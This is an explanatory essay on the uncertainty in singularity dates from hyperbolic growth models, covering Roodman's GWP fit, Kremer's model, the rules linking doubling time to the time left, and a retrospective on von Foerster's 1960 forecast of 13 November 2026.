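# Uncertainty in growth-model estimates of when a singularity arrives

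## What does it mean for a growth model to reach a singularity?

Gross world product (GWP) is the inflation-adjusted value of all the goods and services the world produces in a year. Economists describe its growth as a percentage per year or as a doubling time, the number of years GWP takes to double. GWP last doubled between 2000 and 2019. By the usual estimates, it took about eleven centuries to double after the year 1 CE.

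Some researchers fit this history with an equation in which growth speeds up as the economy or the population gets larger. The equation gives an infinite value at a definite future date, which is called the model's singularity. The word comes from mathematics and doesn't by itself imply anything about machines. No real economy can produce an infinite amount, so calculating the date doesn't settle how useful it is as a forecast. The main estimate here, from Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), has a median date of 2047.

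### Constant and accelerating growth

A quantity grows exponentially when its percentage growth rate stays the same. At 2% a year it doubles about every 35 years, whether it starts at a million or a trillion. Write y for the size of the economy, dy/dt for its increase per year and s for the growth rate:

dy/dt = s·y

The solution is y = y₀·e^(st), where y₀ is the starting value and t is the time since the start. Eventually y becomes enormous, but it is finite at every date.

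Growth is superexponential when the percentage rate itself rises as the quantity grows. The usual way to write this adds one exponent:

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

Dividing by y gives the growth rate, s·y^B. The exponent B, called the scale effect, measures how strongly the growth rate rises with the level of output. When B = 0, the equation is again the exponential one. When B = 1, an economy twice as large grows twice as fast in percentage terms. Roodman's preferred estimate of B for GWP is 0.55, so each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by about 1.46.

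The equation is easier to solve than it looks. Let x = y^(−B), a number that shrinks as y grows. A line of calculus shows that x changes at the constant rate −sB, so x simply falls along a straight line, and a falling straight line hits zero. Turning x back into y gives the solution:

y = (y₀^(−B) − sBt)^(−1/B)

If y starts at y₀ and follows dy/dt = sy^(1+B), the solution for B ≠ 0 is y = y₀x^(−1/B), where x = 1 − sBy₀^(B)t. When s and B are both positive, x reaches zero and y becomes infinite at the finite time t = y₀^(−B)/(sB), which depends only on B and the initial growth rate. If B = 0, x stays at 1 and the formula for the date divides by zero. The solution is then an exponential curve, which has no singularity. Growth that reaches infinity at a finite date is called hyperbolic, though some authors use that word only for the case B = 1.

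A toy series shows the same thing without calculus. Suppose a population of 100 million doubles in 1,000 years, doubles again in 500, then in 250, and so on, each doubling taking half as long as the one before. The total time for all the doublings is

1,000 + 500 + 250 + 125 + … = 2,000 years.

After five doublings the population is 3.2 billion and the year is about 1937. After ten it is 102 billion and the year is 1998. The infinitely many remaining doublings all fit into the next two years. Doubling times halve like this when B = 1. With B = 0.55, each doubling takes about 68% as long as the last, and the doubling times still add up to a finite total of roughly 3,150 years. With B = 0, every doubling takes 1,000 years, so the total grows without limit.

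Acceleration leads to a singularity only if the doubling times shrink fast enough. If successive doublings took 1,000 years, then 1,000/2, 1,000/3, 1,000/4 and so on, growth would speed up for ever, but the total time would also grow without limit. Roodman points out that an influential 1988 model by the demographer Ronald Lee behaves in roughly this way. Its growth rate rises with the logarithm of population and technology rather than with a power of them, so it can accelerate indefinitely without reaching infinity at any date. Over a few thousand years of rough data, the two kinds of curve could look much alike. The singularity therefore depends partly on the choice of a power law, as well as on the historical acceleration.

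The power law is often drawn by plotting the logarithm of GWP against the logarithm of the years remaining until the singularity, which turns the equation into a straight line. When Roodman plots world history this way, the agricultural and industrial revolutions become small wobbles around the line. But the analyst has to choose the singularity date before drawing the graph, and a later date squeezes the most recent points together, which makes any recent slowdown harder to see. Plotting the growth rate of GWP against its level avoids this problem because that graph doesn't require a date.

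### Why growth might rise with size

Economists' reason for expecting B to be above zero starts with the fact that ideas are nonrival, meaning that one person's use of an idea doesn't stop others from using it. Unlike a field, a method of crop rotation can be used by every farmer at the same time. Romer (1990) made the point in terms of recipes, noting that the raw materials people use have stayed the same while the instructions for combining them have become far more sophisticated.

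In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer turned this into a model of population. He assumed that each person has the same small chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. Doubling the population then doubles the number of inventions, and everyone can use all of them, so the growth rate of technology is proportional to population.

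Kremer's other assumption is Malthusian. Land is fixed, so a larger population lowers income per head, and population rises or falls until income returns to the level that just sustains it. Technology therefore determines the size of the population. If land accounts for a third of output, which Kremer considers a generous figure, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people. Together, the two assumptions make the growth rate of population proportional to population, which is the equation above with B = 1.

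The data fit the model surprisingly well for most of history. Across 37 periods from one million BCE to 1990, Kremer found that each additional billion people was associated with population growth about 0.52 percentage points a year faster (standard error 0.03). Growth was near zero when world population was near zero, as the model requires. Dropping everything before 200 BCE barely changed the slope, so the result does not depend on the most speculative numbers. The relationship weakened at the end of the sample, when population growth levelled off.

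Kremer reports that, among societies that had no contact with each other, those with larger initial populations had faster technological change. Societies in contact are not a fair test because ideas cross borders. Belgium is richer than Zaire, although it has fewer people, because Belgians can use what everybody else has invented. This is also Kremer's answer to the objection that China and India had enormous populations for centuries without leading the world in technology.

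A more awkward objection is that inventions may get harder to make as technology advances. Following the economist Charles Jones, Kremer considers an extreme version in which each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage. The population growth rate is then proportional to population raised to the power of about two-thirds. So B falls from 1 to 0.67, which would delay the singularity but not prevent it. The singularity disappears only if research gets hard enough to push B to zero.

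The link from technology to population is less reliable. Families in rich countries have fewer children, so beyond some income better technology no longer means more people. This is one reason to study output instead. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), a plain-language account of his paper, Roodman argues that economic product is a better indicator of the capacity to innovate than population is. A larger economy can put more resources into research, education and equipment, which raise output further. This feedback loop has the same form as Kremer's, but it doesn't need the population to keep growing.

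### The GWP series and its quality

GWP in any year is population multiplied by income per head. Roodman takes population from the ecologist Edward Deevey for years before 10,000 BCE, from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones for 10,000 BCE to 1400 CE, and mostly from the economic historian Angus Maddison for 1500 onward. Income per head for 1 CE, 1000 CE and 1500 onward also comes from Maddison. For 10,000 BCE and earlier, Roodman assumes an income of $400 per person per year, Maddison's figure for subsistence.

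The table gives sample values in 1990 dollars. The error bands come from HYDE, a database of historical population and land use, and Roodman uses them as a rough indicator of how far to trust each observation. The bands are for population, not GWP, and have no stated probability.

| Year | Population | Income per head | GWP | HYDE band | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 million | $400 | $1.6 billion | ±100% | Guessed population, assumed subsistence income |
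| 1 CE | 168 million | $467 | $78 billion | ±75% | Partial censuses, Maddison's income estimate |
| 1700 | 603 million | $658 | $397 billion | ±25% | Maddison's historical estimates |
| 2000 | 6.08 billion | $6,057 | $36.8 trillion | ±1% | Modern statistics |
| 2019 | 7.62 billion | $9,663 | $73.6 trillion | ±1% | Modern statistics, extended with recent growth rates |

From 1 CE, successive doublings in this series took roughly 1,100, 470, 230, 90 and 30 years, shrinking at least as fast as in the toy series. Counting again from 1950, they took about 15, 18 and 21 years. Growth therefore accelerated over the long record but not over the past seventy years, which are the only well-measured part.

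Kremer notes that population estimates after 200 BCE rest mainly on historical sources such as Roman and Chinese censuses, while earlier ones rest on archaeology and anthropology. In a passage that Roodman quotes, McEvedy and Jones wrote of their own methods that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Published totals rarely differ by more than 30% where they overlap, but this agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because compilers have copied and adjusted one another's figures for decades.

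The estimates for 5000 BCE show how much a calculated growth rate can depend on one guess. Roodman's series puts the population that year at 5 million. *Anthropogenic land use estimates for the Holocene* (Klein Goldewijk, Beusen and colleagues, 2017), which describes HYDE, puts it at 19 million, with a range from 2 to 36 million. On Roodman's figures, population growth was about sixteen times faster in the five millennia after 5000 BCE than in the five millennia before, but on the HYDE figures it was less than twice as fast. Roodman declines to use HYDE's population numbers because, he argues, they appear to interpolate older estimates without adding new information. He may well be right, but that does not make the estimate of 5 million any more certain.

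The data on income per head also have gaps. Roodman fills those between Maddison's dates before 1500 by assuming that income rose and fell with population. This seems reasonable over millennia but goes wrong over shorter periods. In his series, income falls from $551 to $541 between 1300 and 1400, whereas historians think the Black Death raised average incomes in Europe because fewer people shared the same land.

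Kremer points out that random errors in the population estimates work against his finding. If a compiler accidentally sets one year's population too low, growth afterwards looks too fast, so a low population seems to cause high growth. A bias shared by the compilers would be more serious, but as far as Kremer can tell, McEvedy and Jones had in mind a history of sudden jumps and plateaus, not steady acceleration.

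### Data, parameters and chance

Even if the equation is right, errors in these data can shift the date. Roodman gives the ancient observations about a third of the weight of modern ones, and he also tests the effect of errors across the whole series. Lowering every value in line with its HYDE band moves the median date from 2047 to 2050, and raising every value moves it to 2043. These small shifts suggest that errors all running in one direction matter little, but they show little about the effect of a single bad observation, such as the one for 5000 BCE. Swapping in a GWP series by the economist Brad De Long, which estimates ancient incomes differently, makes a larger difference. With both series stopped in 2000, the median moves from 2031 to 2022.

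Even with perfect data, s and B would be uncertain, because there are few historical observations to estimate them from. Roodman's preferred fit uses 35, and its estimate of B has a standard error of 0.05. Small changes in B matter because they affect every later doubling. In a toy series whose first doubling takes 1,000 years, all the doublings together take about 3,730 years if B = 0.45 and about 2,760 if B = 0.65. This parameter uncertainty overlaps in practice with the problem of bad data, since measurement error is one reason the parameter estimates are imprecise.

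Even if we knew s and B exactly, the date of the singularity would still depend on chance. A plague can set the economy back, or someone can invent the wheel a thousand years earlier, and because growth depends on the economy's size, early accidents affect all later growth. Roodman's model includes such shocks, so it gives a distribution of dates, while the plain equation gives a single date. Better archaeology would not reduce the spread caused by this process randomness. His simulated ranges include both process randomness and parameter uncertainty, but not the possibility that the equation has the wrong form.

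## How does the time left depend on the doubling time?

If there are no random shocks and the equation dy/dt = s·y^(1+B) holds exactly, the time left until the singularity depends only on the scale effect B and the current growth rate.

### From the growth rate to the date

The solution in the previous section puts the singularity y₀^(−B)/(sB) years away. Today's growth rate is g = s·y₀^B, so y₀^(−B)/s is the same thing as 1/g. Substituting gives the time left, T:

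T = 1/(B·g)

With B = 0.5 and growth of 2% a year, T is 1/(0.5 × 0.02), or 100 years.

The rule also follows from watching the growth rate itself. Because g = s·y^B, a 1% rise in output raises g by about B%. Output rises at the rate g, so the growth rate rises at the rate B·g:

dg/dt = B·g²

The reciprocal 1/g then changes at a rate of −(dg/dt)/g² = −B, so it falls by B years every year. At 2% growth, 1/g is 50 years. If B = 0.5, it falls by half a year each year and reaches zero after a century, at which point growth is infinitely fast.

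B is a pure number, while g carries the units of time and therefore all the information about speed. Ege Erdil's *hyperbolic takeoff* (2022), an essay that applies this equation to AI development, notes that if human history had run a thousand times faster, we would still estimate the same B.

*Historical economic growth trends*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run prospects of AI, extrapolates that an economy growing at 1% a year has about 200 years left, which under this rule corresponds to B = 0.5. The paper finds the historical data consistent with any B from 0.5 to 0.75, and at 0.75 the same economy would have only 133 years left.

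### Three meanings of "doubling time"

Doubling time is a more familiar measure of growth, but it can mean the length of the doubling that just finished, the length of the one about to start, or the time a doubling would take if today's growth rate never changed. When growth is accelerating, the three differ, and each needs its own formula for the time left.

T is proportional to y^(−B), so doubling the economy multiplies the time left by 2^(−B). The next doubling uses up the difference:

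D = T − T·2^(−B), so T = D/(1 − 2^(−B))

When the economy was half its present size, the time left was T·2^B. The last doubling therefore took:

D = T·2^B − T, so T = D/(2^B − 1)

At a constant growth rate g, a doubling takes ln 2/g years, where ln 2 is about 0.693. Putting that into T = 1/(B·g) gives:

T = D/(B·ln 2)

The table shows how many doubling times remain in each case.

| B | Time left ÷ next doubling | Time left ÷ last doubling | Time left ÷ doubling implied by today's rate |
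|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6.29 | 5.29 | 5.77 |
| 0.5 | 3.41 | 2.41 | 2.89 |
| 0.55 | 3.15 | 2.15 | 2.62 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.44 |

With B = 1, the time left equals the time the last doubling took and is twice the time the next one will take. With B = 0.55, a "doubling time of 20 years" could mean 43 years to go if it refers to the last doubling, 63 if it refers to the next one, or 52 if it is calculated from the current growth rate.

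These multiples are the same however fast the economy grows. Erdil considers a hypothetical world that spends its entire output on improving AI systems that can already substitute for human researchers. The first doubling of GWP takes around 70 days, and the singularity arrives after about eight months, roughly 3.5 times as long, which is close to the 3.15 in the table given the rounding. The times deserve little weight, because Erdil bases the growth rate on very rough figures for AI revenue and investment in 2021.

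If the equation held exactly, every completed doubling would give the same date for the singularity. Paul Christiano's *Hyperbolic growth*, a blog post by an AI researcher, lists the doublings of world output since the year 0, using Brad De Long's estimates. Multiplying the length of each doubling by the last-doubling multiple and adding the result to the doubling's end date gives the following dates.

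| Doubling ended | Length in years | Date if B = 1 | Date if B = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 1,000 | 2000 | 3155 |
| 1570 | 600 | 2170 | 2863 |
| 1765 | 200 | 1965 | 2196 |
| 1860 | 100 | 1960 | 2075 |
| 1940 | 40 | 1980 | 2026 |
| 1975 | 15 | 1990 | 2007 |
| 1995 | 20 | 2015 | 2038 |

With B = 1, the dates vary but show no strong trend until the twentieth century. With B = 0.55, they move earlier by more than a thousand years between the first row and the fourth, because the early doublings shortened faster than that value of B allows. The last two rows don't fit either value well. The doubling that ended in 1995 took longer than the one before it, which can't happen in the equation without shocks if B is above zero. As a result, the date moves later by 25 years with B = 1 and by 31 years with B = 0.55. Christiano's figures are rounded and the early ones are very uncertain, so the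 exact dates mean little.

### Three dates from the 2019 data

Roodman's series puts GWP at $36.8 trillion in 2000 and $73.6 trillion in 2019, so the last doubling took almost exactly 19 years. His preferred B is 0.552, and 2^0.552 is 1.466. The last-doubling formula gives

T = 19/0.466 ≈ 41 years,

which puts the singularity near 2060.

The most recent growth rate gives a later date. GWP rose from $71.6 trillion in 2018 to $73.6 trillion in 2019, an increase of 2.9%. The equation uses continuous growth, so the right value for g is the natural logarithm of 1.029, or 2.86% a year. Then

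T = 1/(0.552 × 0.0286) ≈ 63 years,

and the date is near 2082.

Both calculations use the same series and the same B, but they imply different growth rates for 2019. The last-doubling formula assumes that growth accelerates. For a doubling to take 19 years with B = 0.552, growth would have to rise from about 3.0% in 2000 to 4.4% in 2019. Growth averaged 3.8% a year from 2000 to 2010 and 3.5% from 2010 to 2019, with only 2.9% in the final year. The doubling did take 19 years, but growth was faster in the first half. The 2060 date therefore relies on an acceleration that didn't happen, and the 2082 date relies heavily on one slow year.

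There is a third way to do the sum, which ignores recent growth altogether. Roodman's fit supplies a value for s as well as B, so the level of GWP is enough to calculate what the growth rate ought to be. With GWP in billions of dollars, s is 0.000147, and

g = 0.000147 × 73,640^0.552 ≈ 7.1% a year.

The time left is then about 25 years, which puts the singularity in 2044. Roodman's equation also has a depreciation term, but it is far too small to matter at this growth rate. His published median of 2047 comes from a model that starts from the same level of GWP and adds random shocks.

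An economy growing at 7.1% a year doubles in under ten years, but actual growth in 2019 was only 2.9%. The level-based date is calculated as if this shortfall were bad luck and growth returned to 7.1% immediately. Using the observed rate instead is equivalent to permanently reducing the fitted s to about 40% of its value.

Neither assumption looks safe. Roodman finds that GWP growth has persistently accelerated less than his model predicts since 1960, which is a long time for chance alone to explain. But a single year's growth is a poor guide to the next sixty years. If the equation is right at all, 2044 looks too early as a central estimate, because growth would have to more than double immediately.

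### How errors carry into the date

When the calculation starts from the current growth rate, g, the time left, T, is inversely proportional to both B and g. Lowering either by 10% lengthens the time left by about 11%. A change of one standard error (0.05) in Roodman's B therefore moves the 2082 date by about six years.

A one-year growth rate is too noisy for this formula. Raising or lowering the 2019 figure by half a percentage point moves the date to about 2073 or 2095, respectively. The delay is larger because g is in the denominator. Using the GWP growth of 3.6% in 2018 would have put the date near 2070. The rebound of 5.8% in 2010 would have given 2042, and 2009 would have given no date because the world economy shrank. The last doubling is less noisy because it averages over two decades.

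Roodman's other fits to GWP give values of B from 0.43 to 0.63. The lowest comes from adding annual data after 1950, and the highest from starting the series a million years ago and keeping only one observation per decade after 1950. The table gives the date for each method of calculation. The first row uses each B with the s that Roodman estimated alongside it.

| Starting point | Growth rate in 2019 if B = 0.552 | Date if B = 0.43 | Date if B = 0.552 | Date if B = 0.63 |
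|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level of GWP | 7.1% | 2072 | 2044 | 2038 |
| Last doubling, 19 years | 4.4% | 2074 | 2060 | 2054 |
| Growth from 2018 to 2019 | 2.9% | 2100 | 2082 | 2075 |

The level-based date is the most sensitive, moving by 34 years across the row. It would move much further if B changed on its own. With s held at 0.000147, lowering B to 0.43 would cut the calculated growth rate from 7.1% to 1.8% and leave about 128 years to go. But s and B have to be fitted to the data together, and a lower B requires a higher s to reproduce the same history. Roodman's fit with B = 0.43 has an s about two and a half times as large, which offsets much of the effect. Varying B by its standard error while holding s fixed would therefore be a mistake.

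At B = 0.43 the first two rows nearly agree. This fit includes every year since 1950, so the slower growth of recent decades influences it more, and its growth rate for 2019 is about 4.4% rather than 7.1%. Roodman prefers not to use the annual data because short-term swings around a trend could bias B downward. That worry is reasonable, but leaving the data out makes the level-based date 28 years earlier.

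The same percentage error moves the date much further when growth is slow. Erdil gives the example of an economy growing at 0.1% a year in 1 CE. The rule puts the singularity 1,000/B years later, so with B = 1 it would have come around 1000 CE. Erdil takes its absence as evidence against high values of B. Yet even B = 0.55 gives a date that has already passed, around 1819. These dates depend heavily on the 0.1% figure. In Roodman's series, growth in the two centuries on either side of 1 CE was closer to 0.06%, which with B = 0.55 leaves about 3,000 years. The difference of 0.04 percentage points moves the date by some 1,200 years, and is too small for historians to measure for the Roman period.

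### Growth that never reaches a date

Under exponential growth, 1/g stays constant, so the model gives no singularity date, however fast the growth is. *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, gives the example of Moore's Law. Computing speed doubled about every 18 months for fifty years, a roughly ten-billion-fold increase, but a curve like that still has no singularity.

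The closer B is to zero, where there is no singularity, the later the date. At the 2019 growth rate, the singularity would be 700 years away if B = 0.05 and 3,500 years away if B = 0.01. Showing that B is above zero therefore doesn't show that the date is near.

Double-exponential growth, which Ronald Lee's model can produce, is harder to distinguish from hyperbolic growth. Its growth rate, g, itself grows exponentially, so 1/g falls by a fixed percentage each year rather than by a fixed number of years, as it does in hyperbolic growth. It therefore gets ever closer to zero but never reaches it.

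Suppose a double-exponential curve starts with the 2019 growth rate and at first accelerates as quickly as the hyperbolic equation with B = 0.552. After twenty years, its growth rate is 3.9%, compared with 4.2% for the hyperbolic curve. Nobody could distinguish the two from twenty years of real data. But in 2082, when the hyperbolic curve reaches infinity, the double-exponential economy is about 22 times as large as in 2019 and growing at a little under 8% a year. That would still be an extraordinary change, but the double-exponential curve never reaches infinity.

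The philosopher Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that analysts have neglected growth of this kind. The usual power-law equation leaves it out, so an analyst who fits only that equation will get a singularity date whenever the data show acceleration.

Ord also stresses how long the feedback loop takes to go from more output to better technology and back to more output. Growth can reach a singularity only if that time rapidly approaches zero. Roodman has a similar reservation about treating reinvestment as continuous. He thinks this might be accurate enough when growth is 1% a year, but perhaps not when it is 1% an hour.

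This limit would remove the infinity, but it might not much change when very fast growth occurs. With B = 0.552, the economy's next doubling takes one year when just over three years remain before the singularity. In the calculation that gives 2060, this happens around 2057, with GWP about 100 times its 2019 level. If the feedback loop could not produce doublings shorter than a year, the equation would still be roughly right until then. If it stopped speeding up at doublings of ten years, growth would leave the hyperbolic path around 2029, with GWP only about 1.6 times its 2019 level.

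## What became of the forecast for 13 November 2026?

The best-known singularity forecast concerned population, and its date has now passed. Heinz von Foerster, a physicist, and two colleagues in the University of Illinois's electrical engineering department published it in *Science* in November 1960. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) extrapolated from two thousand years of population growth and projected that population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026.

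### The 1960 estimate

Most population models of the time assumed that crowding slows growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for the same food, so their numbers level off. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people are different because they communicate. They form coalitions against natural hazards as well as competing with each other, so a larger population might be better at keeping its members alive. On that hypothesis the growth rate rises with the number of people, which leads to the equation that Kremer later derived from inventions. One way to write its solution is

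N = K/T^k

where N is the population, T is the number of years left until infinity, and K and k are constants. The exponent k is 1/B, so k = 1 means B = 1.

The data were 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. They came from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the *World Almanac*, a League of Nations yearbook and a United Nations bulletin. Von Foerster and colleagues threw out figures that looked copied from one another, and a note adds that they left the year 1958 out of the calculations. They then used least squares, which picks the curve with the smallest total squared distance from the data, to estimate all three unknowns at once:

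- the date was 2026.87, plus or minus 5.50 years
- k was 0.990, plus or minus 0.009, which makes B about 1.01
- K was 179 billion, plus or minus 14 billion

The curve typically differed from the data by about 7%, which is a very good fit for a three-parameter formula covering twenty centuries, given how rough the early estimates are.

According to the paper, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years using the population evidence up to his own day. Elizabeth I could have predicted it to within 110 years, Napoleon to within 30, and an analyst in 1960 to within about 10. Much of this improvement comes from being closer to the date, since each error is between a seventh and a quarter of the time that then remained.

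Von Foerster and his colleagues were also reassured that they had to extrapolate only 4% beyond their last observation. That figure is correct for years, but the extrapolation in population is unlimited, because the curve fits infinitely many doublings into the seven decades between that observation and the forecast date. Extended backward, the curve puts a lone "Adam" about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. Von Foerster's group cheerfully admitted this and said that their assumption about communication loses its meaning so far back.

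### How seriously they meant it

The choice of day was a joke. The fitted value, 0.87 of the way through 2026, falls in mid-November, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist at Rockefeller University, explained this to Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, and pointed out that naming a particular Friday makes no sense when the published error is five and a half years. That error gives a range from spring 2021 to spring 2032, but the original paper gives no probability for the range.

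Von Foerster did not expect an infinite population either. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported this within weeks, describing the equation as an attention-getting way to show that accelerating growth leads to trouble. He thought technology would keep everyone fed, but that our great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" by crowding. He proposed a "peoplo-stat", a thermostat for population that would keep births equal to deaths. In 1960 that meant cutting the birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family.

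Luis Rocha, who discussed the paper with von Foerster, argues that its larger lesson was that past data cannot predict a system that adapts and regulates itself. His article, *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* (Rocha, 2026), is a reply to a retrospective in *Science* by Javier Birchenall, which Rocha thinks overlooks the original paper's humour.

This reading is fair to the man, but it perhaps makes the paper sound less confident than it was. The paper claimed to predict doomsday to within about ten years and expressed "considerable confidence" that technology would keep pace for at least three more generations. The date was a warning about what would happen if behaviour did not change, but the curve was a serious claim about the path population was on, and later data could test it.

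### One history, several dates

The date is less certain than its small error suggests, because the analyst fits it together with the exponent, k, and a change in one can offset a change in the other. A later date flattens the curve near the end of the data, and a higher k steepens it again.

A second curve, with k = 1.04, reaches infinity in 2040 and can be set to agree with the 1960 curve in the years 1 and 1950. Between those years the two never differ by more than 6%, which is less than the typical gap between the 1960 curve and its own data. They separate quickly after 1950. For 2019, the 1960 curve gives 23 billion people and the second gives 11 billion.

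Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette ran into the same trade-off in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population, economic and financial indices* (2001), which used data up to 2000. They tried three dates and found the best exponent for each. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, repeats their results:

| Assumed date | Best-fitting k | Implied B |
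|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.88 | 1.14 |
| 2040 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| 2050 | 1.14 | 0.88 |

Yakovenko considers all three exponents consistent with k = 1, given the scatter in the data. If so, the population totals up to 2000 could hardly distinguish a singularity in 2030 from one in 2050. Johansen and Sornette estimated 2052, plus or minus ten years. Forty more years of data had made the estimated date 25 years later, a shift more than four times the error published in 1960.

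The 1960 error estimate was too small partly because least squares, used in this way, treats deviations from the curve as unrelated measurement errors. In reality, deviations persist, and a great plague can hold population below its earlier path for generations. Two neighbouring estimates that both fall below the curve may therefore reflect a single event, and counting them as independent evidence makes the date look more certain than it is.

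The equation also assumes that population follows the curve exactly from 1960 onward, with scatter only in the earlier data. The ±5.5 years therefore covers uncertainty about where the curve lies, but not the effects of future plagues, wars and baby booms. A growth model that includes such shocks has to estimate their size and how long their effects last, which fitting the level of population against the date does not do.

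### Checks against later population

The first objections came quickly. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists two batches of letters that *Science* printed in 1961. Sciencing's *How A 1960's Physicist Predicted The World Is Going To End* names the demographer Ansley Coale among the correspondents and calls the debate petty at times. Some critics found the conclusions plainly absurd (UA.News, *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true*, 2026). Others objected that the model ignored practical limits on how fast people can multiply (IBTimes UK, *Another Doomsday?*, 2026).

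That last objection is easy to check with arithmetic. Suppose a quarter of all people are women of childbearing age, each of them has a baby every year and nobody dies. The population then grows by 25% a year. The 1960 curve passes that rate at the end of 2022, so it had to fail by then, about four years before its doomsday, whatever happened to food or technology. But this argument gives only a latest possible date for the failure. Nobody in 1961 could have used it to work out whether the curve would hold until 1970 or 2020.

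*The scientific revolution in demography* (Umpleby, 1990) cites a reply from von Foerster, Mora and Amiot in June 1961 and another in 1962, titled *"Projections" versus "Forecasts" in Human Population Studies*. Demographers use "projection" for a calculation of what happens if a trend continues, and "forecast" for a prediction that it will. The subtitle of the 1960 article is a projection, since it gives the date at which population becomes infinite *if* it grows as it has for two millennia.

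The curve then predicted population rather well. The mathematician James Serrin returned to it in *Science* in 1975 with *Is Doomsday on Target?*. In *Binary Population Growth Processes* (1983), the physicist Richard Fowler used the same law, taking it as an empirical finding that population grows at a rate proportional to its square, which is the equation with B = 1. Stuart Umpleby followed in 1987 with *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*.

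The table compares the 1960 formula's predictions with actual world population. The actual figures for 1960, 1974, 1987 and 2011 are round numbers from a booklet by the environmental group Quaker Earthcare Witness (2021). Those for 2000 and 2019 are from Roodman's series. Growth is the yearly average since the row above.

| Year | Curve, billions | Actual, billions | Curve's growth | Actual growth |
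|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | | |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 2.2% | 1.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.1% | 1.5% |
| 2011 | 11.6 | 7.0 | 4.9% | 1.3% |
| 2019 | 23.2 | 7.6 | 9.1% | 1.1% |

Umpleby was right that population was ahead of the forecast. The world reached four billion about six years earlier than forecast, and five billion nearly three years earlier. Willms (2010), in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found population still ahead in 1994, halfway to the forecast date. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation began to lose accuracy around 1993, which is close to Willms's date.

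The growth columns show the shortfall much earlier. Between 1974 and 1987 population grew by 1.7% a year when the curve required 2.2%, so its lead over the curve was already shrinking. Cohen, whom UA.News cites, dates the peak in the growth rate to the early 1960s, soon after the article came out. The acceleration on which the formula depends had stopped, but for the next thirty years the world still had more people than the formula gave. Comparing levels couldn't show the problem until that lead had run out.

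The curve was 13% too high by 2000 and about three times too high by 2019. The published error on the date does not explain the gap. If the singularity is moved to spring 2032, the late end of the range, and the other constants stay the same, the curve still gives 13.7 billion people for 2019. After adding the data since 1960, Willms concluded that the data no longer supported the model and proposed replacements that have five free parameters and level off at a maximum population.

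The formula gives a population of 179 billion one year before the forecast date. *Doomsday-Prognose 2026*, on the news aggregator HeadTopics, reports that there were about 8.3 billion people when the date arrived. It also cites the United Nations' 2024 projections, which put the population at 8.2 billion in 2024 and show it peaking at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

### The change in the mechanism

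Medicine, sanitation and better food supplies cut death rates in the middle of the twentieth century while birth rates stayed high, so population rose above the curve. Then birth rates fell too. IBTimes UK reports that the global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960. According to Nater (2026), in *Experts*, two-thirds of the world's people live in countries where fertility is below 2.1 children per woman, roughly the number needed to replace each generation.

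Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". This is true of the equation but a little unfair to the article, which ends by recommending smaller families. Births have since fallen by about as much as von Foerster and his co-authors wanted. They had thought this would require a deliberate control mechanism, and they discussed taxing families with more than two children.

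A better fit to the same 24 population estimates would not have helped. For nearly all of the two thousand years they cover, a society that could support more people soon had more people, so the estimates contain almost no information about what happens when this stops being true. In 1960, the evidence that it could stop was in the birth records of countries such as France and Britain, where families had been getting smaller since the nineteenth century. The change did not show in world totals because growth elsewhere was speeding up.

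A long, close fit therefore offers only limited reassurance about any of these models. It is evidence that one mechanism operated throughout the sample, but little evidence of how long that mechanism will last. Roodman's model uses output, which avoids the link that broke, but output growth depends on its own feedback loop, which could weaken for other reasons.

### The 2025 re-examination

Victor Yakovenko, a physicist at the University of Maryland, has refitted the population record from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He plots 1/N, the inverse of population, against time. If B = 1, the plot is a straight line, and the singularity date is where it reaches zero.

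He finds several stages where von Foerster's team saw one curve. From 10,000 to 3000 BCE growth was roughly exponential and extremely slow, with population taking about 2,800 years to multiply by 2.7. (The abstract prints 2,080 years, but only 2,800 agrees with the other fitted numbers.) Growth then began to speed up gently, following

dN/dt = N/a + N²/C

The first term is ordinary exponential growth, with the constant a equal to those 2,800 years. The second is hyperbolic and dominates as N grows. Up to about 1700, the curve pointed to a singularity in the year 3130. Around 1693 the fitted constants change, the hyperbolic term becomes about four times as strong, and the projected date moves eleven centuries earlier, to 2030.

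If Yakovenko is right, the claim about Elizabeth I is badly wrong, because an analyst working from the record up to 1600 would have missed the 2026 date by about 1,100 years, not 110. The two papers disagree partly because they use different historical data. Yakovenko's early figures come from HYDE. If Roodman is right that these interpolate older estimates, the smooth exponential growth of the first stage may be partly a result of the interpolation. The break around 1700 is harder to dismiss. Yakovenko attributes it to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, although 1693 is early for either, and shows that atmospheric carbon dioxide rose in step with population from 1700 to 2000.

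He regards the new date of 2030 as essentially confirming the hyperbolic pattern found in 1960. The confirmation is fairly weak, because both fits draw on the growth between 1700 and the 1950s. After 2000, the plot of inverse population bends away from the straight line, and the population is no longer on course to become infinite.

To describe the bend, Yakovenko borrows a formula from physics that keeps 1/N from reaching zero:

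N = C/√((2030 − t)² + 32²)

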